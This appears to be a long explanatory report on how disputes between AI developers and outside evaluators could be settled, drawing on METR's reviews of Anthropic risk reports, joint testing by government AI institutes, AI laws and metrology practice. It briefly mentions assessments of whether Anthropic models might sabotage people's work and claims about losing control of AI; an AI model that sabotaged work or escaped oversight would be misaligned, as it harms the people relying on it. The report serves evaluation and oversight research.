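Anthropic had the last word because the threshold belongs to its own safety policy. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The company wrote the rule, revised it, supplied the measurements and judged the result. METR could put its doubts on the record, which an outsider without access could not have done.

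Anthropic later announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team has six people, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. A developer without a veto can still have the right to redact, and the assessment METR published three weeks after the announcement was heavily redacted. Anthropic also states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is not obvious how a team that works on the company's computers is operationally independent of it.

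Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra says outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If the evidence is public, scientists can form their own opinions and tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. The scientific community would then, in effect, have the last word, as it does in most of science. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited time make full transparency impossible. METR's investigation of a hacking incident included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

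Cotra also thinks talk of auditing is premature, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An adjudicator couldn't rule on them either. Vagueness is less of a problem in disputes over benchmark scores, such as the one over o3, where the claim was a percentage on a named set of problems.

### Settling by revision

Sometimes the two sides settle part of a dispute by correcting the developer's report. METR and Anthropic first tried this in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accompanied a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and both documents were revised before publication. In the spring of 2026, METR kept a fuller record of what changed.

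In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

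The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so one who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, but did not question the employees whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

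METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it shared two versions. The original review covers the report as it then stood. In the updated review, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the statement about the survey and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from that version. It published both and recommends that readers use the original.

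This procedure works well for correcting factual errors. METR could see the survey questions and ask about individual replies, and within two months it had found an inaccurate sentence and got Anthropic to agree to change it. Anthropic couldn't fix the mistake quietly because the original review is public. An arbitrator would hardly have done better on this point, and would probably have taken longer.

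The larger disagreements remained. The updated review still contains four issues that METR labels significant and three it labels minor. One significant issue is that a survey of employees is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as METR had found in a controlled trial with programmers. Another is that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%, but it could not make Anthropic run one.

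METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests of the model and the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. But that record of use did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR states that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report, and anyone deciding before release would have had to rely much more on that evidence. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but doesn't show that the company had good enough evidence when it made its decision.

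### What developers do with the findings

Publishing a finding does not force a developer to act on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to find out how often developers do act. They extracted 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

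Many of those findings called for no response, so the researchers kept only adverse results that came from evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, of which 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

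The 86% is best read as the share of serious findings for which an outsider can't confirm that the company did anything. Companies may have acted on some of the 154 warnings, since a company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, because describing a repair can show attackers where to look. They also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. Judging whether a response is "proportionate" involves some discretion too.

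The coding also can't separate findings that a developer rejected from findings it neglected, because a public rebuttal doesn't count as a mitigation. A developer that proved a bad result came from a faulty test would be coded the same as one that never read the report. The study measures how often companies visibly act on findings, but not how often they dispute them or how often those disputes are justified.

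Even so, the missing record is a problem, because if a company silently rejects a finding, the evaluator can't answer its reasons and a later expert can't tell whether there was a dispute. Requiring developers to reply in public, even just to explain why they disagree, would make disputes visible without deciding them. Governments have rarely intervened. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had some use in policy, with binding action in only one case. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

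### What the law allows a regulator or court to decide

Laws on frontier AI give some public authorities power over developers, but none of the five measures below creates a tribunal for disputed test results.

| Measure | Status | Who could rule on a contested result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, when it decides on compliance or systemic risk, with review by EU courts |
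| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Nobody under the Code itself |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A state court, if the Attorney General sues |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A state court, if the Attorney General sues |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A pledge that companies had signed by October 2026 | Nobody, as Anthropic describes the pledge |

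The European Commission comes closest to having the last word. If the evaluator in the network example took its result to the Commission, it would have no right to a ruling, because the AI Act's formal complaint procedure for these models is for companies that build products on them. It could still send its evidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It could also go to the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

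The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run the tests. They can get access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and a developer that refuses access can be fined. This power addresses a weakness in the private arrangements, where the evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show. The act leaves the details of such evaluations, including how to select the experts, to further rules.

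If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has the right to be heard first, and the EU's courts can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When the courts review the Commission's other decisions, they examine whether these are lawful, and they usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions unless it has made a clear error.

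The Commission can do all of this without saying whether 12 or 5 was the correct count. It has to decide whether the developer has met its duties and whether the model is too risky, and breaking into 5 of the 20 networks might already be enough. A developer could also object that the Commission investigates, arranges the test and decides on the penalty, so independent review comes only in court. The choice of experts could raise objections too, because the act requires them to be independent of all AI providers, and experienced evaluators tend to have worked with the companies. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the AI Office and also receives access and tokens from developers.

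The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers send the evaluators' reports, or summaries of them, to the AI Office as far as confidentiality allows, but they don't have to endorse them. The AI Office may therefore receive two conflicting results about one model, and the Code has no procedure for reconciling them.

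Courts have a narrower question to decide under California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. These developers must also describe their approach to using outside evaluators, though they don't have to hire any. They may redact trade secrets and other sensitive material, but they must explain the redactions as far as secrecy permits and keep the full text for five years, so a court could still examine the redacted material long after a dispute began.

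The Attorney General can sue a developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If the developer in the network example had publicly ruled out harm on that scale because its model broke into only 5 networks, a court might have to weigh that result against the evaluator's count of 12. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had run an honest, competent test on a small budget would have a good defence even if the evaluator's figure was closer to what attackers could do. The evaluator couldn't bring the case itself, because only the Attorney General can enforce these penalties.

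New York's RAISE Act now follows California's approach closely. It adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that ban would have had to decide how dangerous the model was, and probably whose tests to believe. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

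Anthropic reports that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. If they keep the pledge, developers will have more outside results to dispute, and developers and evaluators will still have to arrange for someone to settle those disputes.

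## How do laboratories find out whose result is off?

Laboratories that disagree about a measurement can organise an interlaboratory comparison, in which several of them measure the same item and compare results. The organiser chooses an item that won't change in transit, such as a steel block sent from one laboratory to the next or a well-mixed batch of serum divided among them. The laboratories follow a common protocol that specifies which quantity to measure, how to handle the item and how many times to repeat the measurement. Each laboratory reports a value with its measurement uncertainty, ideally before seeing the others' results. The organiser then checks how far each value is from the assigned value.

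A laboratory can look wrong because the assigned value is wrong. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, explains in its leaflet *Understanding PT performance assessment* that the international standard for these exercises lets the organiser derive that value from the participants' results. If most participants share a fault, a laboratory that measured correctly will appear to be off.

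### Variation within and between laboratories

Before blaming anyone, the organiser needs to know how much results vary when nobody has made a mistake. ISO, the international standards body, covers this in a series of standards numbered 5725. An early edition, *Precision of test methods* (1986), starts from the observation that tests on apparently identical material, in apparently identical circumstances, don't generally give identical results. The series splits each result into three parts:

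y = m + B + e

Here y is a single result and m is the average over all laboratories. B is the laboratory's deviation from that average, which stays the same when the laboratory repeats the test, and e is a random error that changes every time. The variance of e is the repeatability variance, σ_r². The variance of B is the between-laboratory variance, σ_L². Their sum is the reproducibility variance, σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r². Engineers who study gauges use "reproducibility" for the between-laboratory part alone, as *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) notes.

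Suppose four laboratories each test an AI model five times on the same tasks, using their own harnesses. Their averages are 46%, 51%, 59% and 64%, and the repeats within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of the four averages is 64.7. Run-to-run variation accounts for 2²/5 = 0.8 of that, which leaves a between-laboratory variance of 63.9, or a standard deviation of about 8 points. If every laboratory ran the test fifty times, the run-to-run contribution would fall to 0.08, but the between-laboratory standard deviation would still be about 8 points. An evaluator who repeats its own test and reports a small margin of error has measured only the run-to-run variation, which is the smaller part.

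ISO 5725 also provides tests for spotting a laboratory whose results don't fit with the others. Mandel's h is a laboratory's distance from the overall average, divided by the spread between laboratories. Mandel's k compares the scatter of a laboratory's repeats with everyone else's. Cochran's test checks whether the laboratory with the most scattered repeats varies too much to be grouped with the rest. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018), a comparison of ways to measure the stiffness and damping of porous materials, uses both Mandel's and Cochran's tests. In the AI example, two laboratories are high and two are low. The two furthest are 9 points from the average, which gives an h of about 1.1, so neither stands out, and the organiser can't attribute the large disagreement to any one laboratory.

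Even close agreement wouldn't prove that the laboratories were right. ISO (1998) defines precision as how closely results agree with each other, and trueness as how closely the average of many results agrees with the true or accepted value. Four laboratories using the same faulty answer key could have high precision but poor trueness.

AI tests fit the ISO method only loosely. ISO limits its basic method to standardised procedures that several laboratories use regularly, and the method assumes that results are roughly normally distributed. Hardly any test of AI agents is that standardised, and a single attempt at a task can only pass or fail. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) adapts the approach to pass-or-fail measurements by using a beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of a pass varies between laboratories.

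### The E_n score

To compare two results, or one result and an assigned value, laboratories often use the E_n score:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

The x's are the two results. Each U is an expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty, so that the range from x − U to x + U has a confidence level of about 95%. The square root combines the two uncertainties, assuming that the errors are independent and will sometimes partly cancel. Eurachem counts an E_n between −1 and 1 as agreement. The kitchen scales from earlier showed 500 g and 520 g, and each was accurate to ±15 g. Their E_n is 20/21.2, or 0.94, so they only just agree.

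Calibration laboratories often use this score, as do national metrology institutes, whose results also sometimes disagree. Many schemes that grade routine laboratories instead use z-scores, which compare a laboratory's error with a tolerance the organiser chooses.

A large E_n can mean that the value is wrong, the stated uncertainty is wrong, or both, as Eurachem notes of a closely related score. Under the formula, a laboratory can also pass by claiming a very wide uncertainty, although its customers may then find the result useless.

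### A dispute between 62% and 48%

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 200 tasks and reports that it solved 62%. The developer runs the same tasks and reports 48%. The developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards at 50%, so whether it must add them depends on which result is right.

If both sides count only sampling error, the standard uncertainty of each score is √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the score. This gives 3.4 points for the evaluator and 3.5 for the developer. Doubling them gives expanded uncertainties of 6.9 and 7.1 points, so E_n is 14/√(6.9² + 7.1²), or about 1.4. Sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the discrepancy.

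Now suppose the developer argues that each side's uncertainty should include the variation between harnesses seen in the four-laboratory exercise, which had a standard deviation of 8 points. Each standard uncertainty then rises to about 8.7 points and E_n falls to 0.57, so the results now agree.

| What each side counts | Evaluator | Developer | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 62% ± 7 | 48% ± 7 | 1.4 |
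| Sampling error, plus 3.5 points for the harness | 62% ± 10 | 48% ± 10 | 1.0 |
| Sampling error, plus 8 points for the harness | 62% ± 17 | 48% ± 17 | 0.57 |

The first and last rows use the same model runs, but the verdict changed because the uncertainty budget (the list of error sources and their sizes) changed. A harness term of only 3.5 points is enough to change the verdict, so whoever sets the budget largely decides the dispute.

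The uncertainty budget also affects the safety decision. With sampling error alone, the evaluator's whole range is above 50%, while the developer's runs from 41% to 55%. With the wider budget, both ranges include 50%. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to prefer large uncertainties, but it can't then claim to have shown that the model is below the threshold. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a decision rule for who gets the benefit of the doubt.

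Whether the 8 points belong in the uncertainty budget depends on what the two sides want to measure. If they want to know how the model performs in a typical harness, their own harnesses are two samples from many, and the variation between them should count. If each side wants to know how the model performs in its own harness, the harness isn't a source of error. If they want to know the most the model can do, as is usual for a dangerous capability, the developer's weaker harness is no reason to widen the range around the evaluator's 62%.

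Laboratories can't simply borrow a figure for between-laboratory variation either. ISO (2010) guidance on using such figures in an uncertainty estimate includes steps for showing that the laboratory's bias is under control and for verifying its repeatability. The developer would similarly need to show that its harness behaves like those in the four-laboratory exercise.

Even with an agreed budget, E_n can show only that two results conflict. To find out which one is off, the two sides need a third result that both accept as a reference. If a trusted laboratory got 60% ± 4, the evaluator's E_n against it would be 0.25 and the developer's would be −1.5, counting only sampling error, so the developer's result would be the one to investigate. Using the average of the two disputed scores as the reference would not help, because both scores are 7 points away from it.

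### When both sides use the same tasks

The calculation above treats the two sides' errors as independent, but both sides used the same 200 tasks. If the set happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores will be too high, so the errors are correlated. Much of this shared error cancels when you subtract one score from the other. The ordinary E_n formula ignores this and so overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

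A paired analysis compares the results task by task. Suppose both sides' runs succeeded on 90 tasks and both failed on 70. On 34 tasks only the evaluator's run succeeded, and on 6 only the developer's did. The totals are still 124 and 96 successes, or 62% and 48%. The standard uncertainty of the 14-point difference is 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 when the scores are treated as independent. Dividing the difference by twice its standard uncertainty gives 2.3 instead of 1.4, so the evidence of a real discrepancy is much stronger.

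Pairing also lets an expert focus on the logs for the 40 tasks with different outcomes, which may show that the developer's harness ran out of tokens or that the evaluator's scorer accepted a shortcut. But a paired analysis can't reveal a fault that affects both sides equally, such as a mistake in a shared answer key, and it doesn't settle whether the difference between harnesses should count as error.

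### Government institutes test the same models

The closest thing to an interlaboratory comparison of AI evaluations is a series of joint tests by the international network that wrote the guide for outside testers. When the tests began, it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Two of its members, Singapore and Korea, later ran another test together.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
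|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia in one language each |
| Third, 2025 | Four main models, unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking challenges | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
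| Singapore and Korea, 2026 | Three, unnamed | Twelve office, customer service and similar tasks | Both institutes, with separate software |

In the pilot, small differences in method had large effects. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but Singapore got 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% ± 0.6 and the US 96.4% ± 0.5. The teams shared code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to token limits and to the software that extracts the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

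The network doesn't specify in its account whether its margins are standard uncertainties or 95% ranges. The UK and US scores have an E_n of almost exactly 1 if the margins are standard uncertainties, but about 2 if they are 95% ranges, which would mean the two institutes still disagreed after the debugging. A laboratory in a metrology comparison would have had to state which it was using.

Debugging couldn't remove the difference in the reading test results, because the institutes had chosen different prompts to see how much this mattered. The US asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while Singapore and the UK used basic instructions. On an accuracy measure that gives partial credit, the US got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The network recommended reporting the range of performance across prompting strategies rather than choosing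 one result as correct, and noted that the right amount of refinement depends on the purpose of the test.

These three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. In the hypothetical dispute, using that figure for the harness would give an E_n of about 0.85, which counts as agreement. But three laboratories are far too few to estimate the standard deviation well. If laboratory scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 30 points, and below 3.5 the two results would count as disagreeing.

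### Separate software for the same tasks

Singapore and Korea came closer to the situation where a developer and an evaluator each build their own test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes how each institute contributed six scenarios in which an agent handles sensitive data, such as onboarding an employee or processing a refund. Both institutes ran all twelve scenarios ten times per model. They used the same scoring criteria and the same AI judge, but built their harnesses and simulated tools separately. The table shows how many runs met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

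| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 10 of 60 (17%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Singapore's | B | 35 of 60 (58%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Singapore's | C | 14 of 60 (23%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Korea's | A | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Korea's | B | 20 of 55 (36%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Korea's | C | 10 of 52 (19%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other. For Model B on Singapore's scenarios, the gap is 23 points, which gives an E_n of about 1.3 if the runs are treated as independent. With six comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap that extreme about one time in twenty. Nearly all the difference is in correctness, since Model B was fully safe in 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's.

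The institutes also ranked the models differently. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs (93.5%, against 86.4% for Model A), but Model A met the most in Korea's runs (90.2%, against 84.5% for Model B). A developer could have cited whichever institute ranked its model higher.

Part of the variation comes from a scoring rule. Singapore excluded 17 runs on Korea's scenarios that didn't finish within its step limit, which is why its totals there are below 60. If those runs counted as failures, Model B's 36% would fall to 33%, almost the same as Korea's figure. The rule can't explain the 23-point gap, because Singapore excluded no runs on its own scenarios. Baek and colleagues took the variation as evidence that independently built software makes results hard to reproduce. They had kept the differences between the two set-ups to observe the same problem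 under different conditions. They therefore did not try to bring the scores into line, as the pilot teams had.

### Settings, faulty tasks and translations

The hacking part of the third exercise tested settings one at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the British, European and Australian teams started from a shared baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then each varied a different setting. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success in the main statistical model, and doubling the token limit hardly helped. The models were weak by current standards, and the UK institute's later experiment with much larger token limits had a very different result.

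Two models each attempted a set of 79 tasks repeatedly. One had both successes and failures on 45 of the tasks, and the other on 39. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Differences between repeated attempts are the within-laboratory part of the variation, and an evaluator can measure them without outside help.

The teams also found faults in the tests. One task's instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Signs of trouble with the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, although some of those tasks were still solvable. The report's analysis shows that Model E got worse at higher randomness settings while Model F was largely unaffected, but its list of key findings reverses the two.

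In the second exercise, translation sometimes changed the item under test, as if laboratories in a chemistry comparison had received samples with different contents. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt about forging handwriting that, in Malay, became a much more innocent-sounding request to copy it. Canadian reviewers found that a Cantonese prompt about copyright no longer described an offence, because T. S. Eliot's poems had entered the public domain in Canada.

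### AI judges and human annotators

Scoring was another source of disagreement. The later exercises used AI models to judge thousands of answers and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. In the second exercise, the AI judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful information, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning.

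In the Japanese team's data, human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable. The AI judge rejected 41 of those 81 and none of the answers that the humans had accepted. A laboratory using the judge would therefore have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, while one using human annotators would have reported about 80%. Testing more answers would not have closed the gap, because the judge's errors all raised the score.

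Human verdicts were also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and one reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. The Japanese annotators could see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. For the third exercise, the organisers kept the AI judge's verdicts out of the main annotation sheets.

Disagreement was higher in the third exercise, where judges had to assess everything an agent did instead of a single answer. Depending on the language, one AI judge differed from humans in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin. Some tasks were ambiguous enough that human annotators could reasonably disagree with each other,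 for example about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

Singapore and Korea got much better agreement by asking narrower questions. Their judge checked whether an email disclosed any API keys (the passwords that programs use) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". When humans checked a tenth of the runs, the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore and 95.6% for Korea. These figures aren't directly comparable with the third exercise, because one run contains many criteria and most are easy. Agreement on whole runs in Singapore's check was 91.7%, still a clear improvement. The remaining disputes were mostly about interpretation. In one case, an agent never opened the files that contained secrets. The judge marked this as safe, but the human thought the agent's ability to protect the secrets hadn't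 been tested.

### No grades and no rulings

None of these exercises graded an institute or ruled on a discrepancy. The organisers set no assigned value for a model's score, and in the second and third exercises they said that test results were not the main focus. The network has since produced its guide for outside testers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces, but the guide makes nobody responsible for deciding between conflicting results.

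The closest thing to a verdict came in the pilot, when Singapore agreed to correct its mathematics score after the teams had worked together to find the cause of the discrepancy. The teams had an open model that anyone could rerun, they shared their code and logs, and no product launch depended on the result.

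## What happens when the best laboratories still disagree?

A laboratory that doubts its own result can usually send the item to a better laboratory, but national metrology institutes have no higher laboratory to turn to. These institutes, such as NIST in the United States, the PTB in Germany and the National Research Council (NRC) in Canada, maintain their countries' measurement standards. External evaluators of AI models are in a similar position when they disagree, because none of them ranks above the others.

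### The mutual recognition arrangement

In October 1999 the directors of the national measurement institutes began signing an arrangement to accept each other's standards and calibration certificates, so that a measurement made in one country would count in another. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew it up. Signing it creates no obligation in national or international law, under the CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). The arrangement has still grown, and by May 2025 it had 258 participants and 1,956 comparisons, according to the *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025) of the CCM, the CIPM's expert committee on mass.

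Of those comparisons, 1,224 were key comparisons, which test the main techniques in a field. The organisers combine the results into a *key comparison reference value*, which serves as the assigned value. An institute's *degree of equivalence* is its distance from that value, together with the uncertainty of that distance. In the 2024 comparison of kilograms, the NRC was 20.2 µg above the reference value, with an expanded uncertainty of 19.8 µg, which gives an E_n score of 1.02, just outside agreement. Under the arrangement, the reference value is usually a good approximation to the true unit, but not necessarily the best one, so a degree of equivalence mainly shows how well an institute agrees with its colleagues.

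Institutes also declare what they can measure and how accurately. Experts from other institutes review these claims and the quality system behind them, and may visit the laboratory. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental laboratory near Paris, publishes the approved claims and the comparison results in a free database, as described in BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015).

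An institute generally can't withdraw a bad result from a key comparison, but if it considers the result unrepresentative, it can ask for a further comparison with one or more of the original participants. If a significant deviation persists, the institute must either remove the affected service from the database or publish a larger uncertainty for it. Disputes about how the arrangement works go first to a technical or regional committee and then to the CIPM, but nobody is responsible for declaring one institute's value the true one.

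### Testing whether the results are consistent

Organisers check whether the results differ by more than the stated uncertainties can explain. They usually calculate the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x_ref)² / uᵢ²

Here xᵢ is one laboratory's result, uᵢ is its standard uncertainty and x_ref is the reference value. If the uncertainties are realistic, χ² should be close to ν, the number of laboratories minus one. The set fails if χ² exceeds a limit that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. A Birge ratio, √(χ²/ν), of 3 means that the results scatter about three times as widely as the laboratories' uncertainties imply. The four hypothetical AI laboratories from earlier have a Birge ratio of about 9 if their uncertainties include only run-to-run variation.

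The χ² test can miss a serious disagreement between the two best laboratories. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) lists the results of the 2021 comparison of kilograms, in which the NRC and the PTB differed by 50 µg. Their combined standard uncertainty was 18 µg, so their E_n score was 1.4. Yet χ² for all nine institutes was about 8.9, well below the limit of 15.5. The other seven had standard uncertainties of 23 to 108 µg, so their results were compatible with a wide range of reference values.

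If the set fails, the organisers can exclude some results, but the odd laboratory out may be the only one that avoided a common mistake. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, proposed on behalf of a group of statistical advisers that organisers should exclude results for substantive reasons, and treat a statistical anomaly only as a prompt to look more closely. In one fairly clear case from the 2024 comparison, China's institute, NIM, had weighed two standards on the same balance, and one result was 195 µg out of line with the other. NIM and the BIPM couldn't find the cause but agreed to exclude the outlying standard from the calculation.

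Organisers can instead multiply every uncertainty by a factor large enough for the set to pass. This doesn't change the relative weights, so the weighted mean stays the same. But it penalises a careful laboratory as much as a careless one, and it doesn't show where the error is. A variant adds an equal allowance to each laboratory's uncertainty. Metrologists call this allowance dark uncertainty because nobody has identified its source. It makes the weights more equal, so laboratories that claimed very small uncertainties lose influence.

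In exceptional cases, a committee can decline to publish a reference value and report only the differences between pairs of institutes. This avoids endorsing a number that may be meaningless, but it leaves users without a value to work with. For example, a manufacturer of weights needs a single value for the kilogram, but a comparison of ten institutes would produce 45 pairwise differences.

### The kilogram

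Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder at the BIPM. Institutes could settle a disagreement by tracing their weights back to it. The definition now rests on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. Any institute with the right equipment can determine an object's mass directly from this definition, which metrologists call *realising* the kilogram. Some institutes use a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. Others take a nearly perfect silicon sphere and add up the masses of its atoms.

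The institutes' experiments disagreed before the new definition took effect. In 2017 the CCM reviewed eight measurements of the Planck constant and found differences as large as four standard uncertainties. If each institute had relied on its own experiment, the kilogram would have varied slightly from country to country. The CCM therefore asked them all to use a *consensus value* until their results agreed well enough.

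The CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains how this works. Every few years, institutes determine the mass of one or two standards with their own experiments and send them to the BIPM. The BIPM weighs the standards against each other and against its own, which preserve the mass scale of the old prototype. The reference value is the average of the institutes' results, weighted by their uncertainties. A CCM task group then averages the last three reference values and expresses the consensus as a correction to the prototype's mass.

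| In force from | Mass of the old prototype | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

The latest change happened largely because old data dropped out of the average. A 2016 pilot study had given a value about 30 µg away from the later comparisons, a gap the CCM (2022) had already noted.

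The CCM set the consensus value's uncertainty at 20 µg, although the uncertainty calculated for the 2026 average is only 4.7 µg. It chose the larger figure because it is typical of a mature experiment and wide enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. This choice disadvantages the best institutes most. The NRC's own experiment has a standard uncertainty of about 12 µg, but the BIPM told laboratories to allow for the consensus value's 20 µg in the capabilities they publish.

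The CCM also limits each change in the consensus value to 5 µg, to keep the mass scale steady. The three reference values behind the 2026 consensus average −14.9 µg, but because of this limit the committee adopted −12 µg. It published both figures. The corrections are a few parts per billion, too small to matter to most users.

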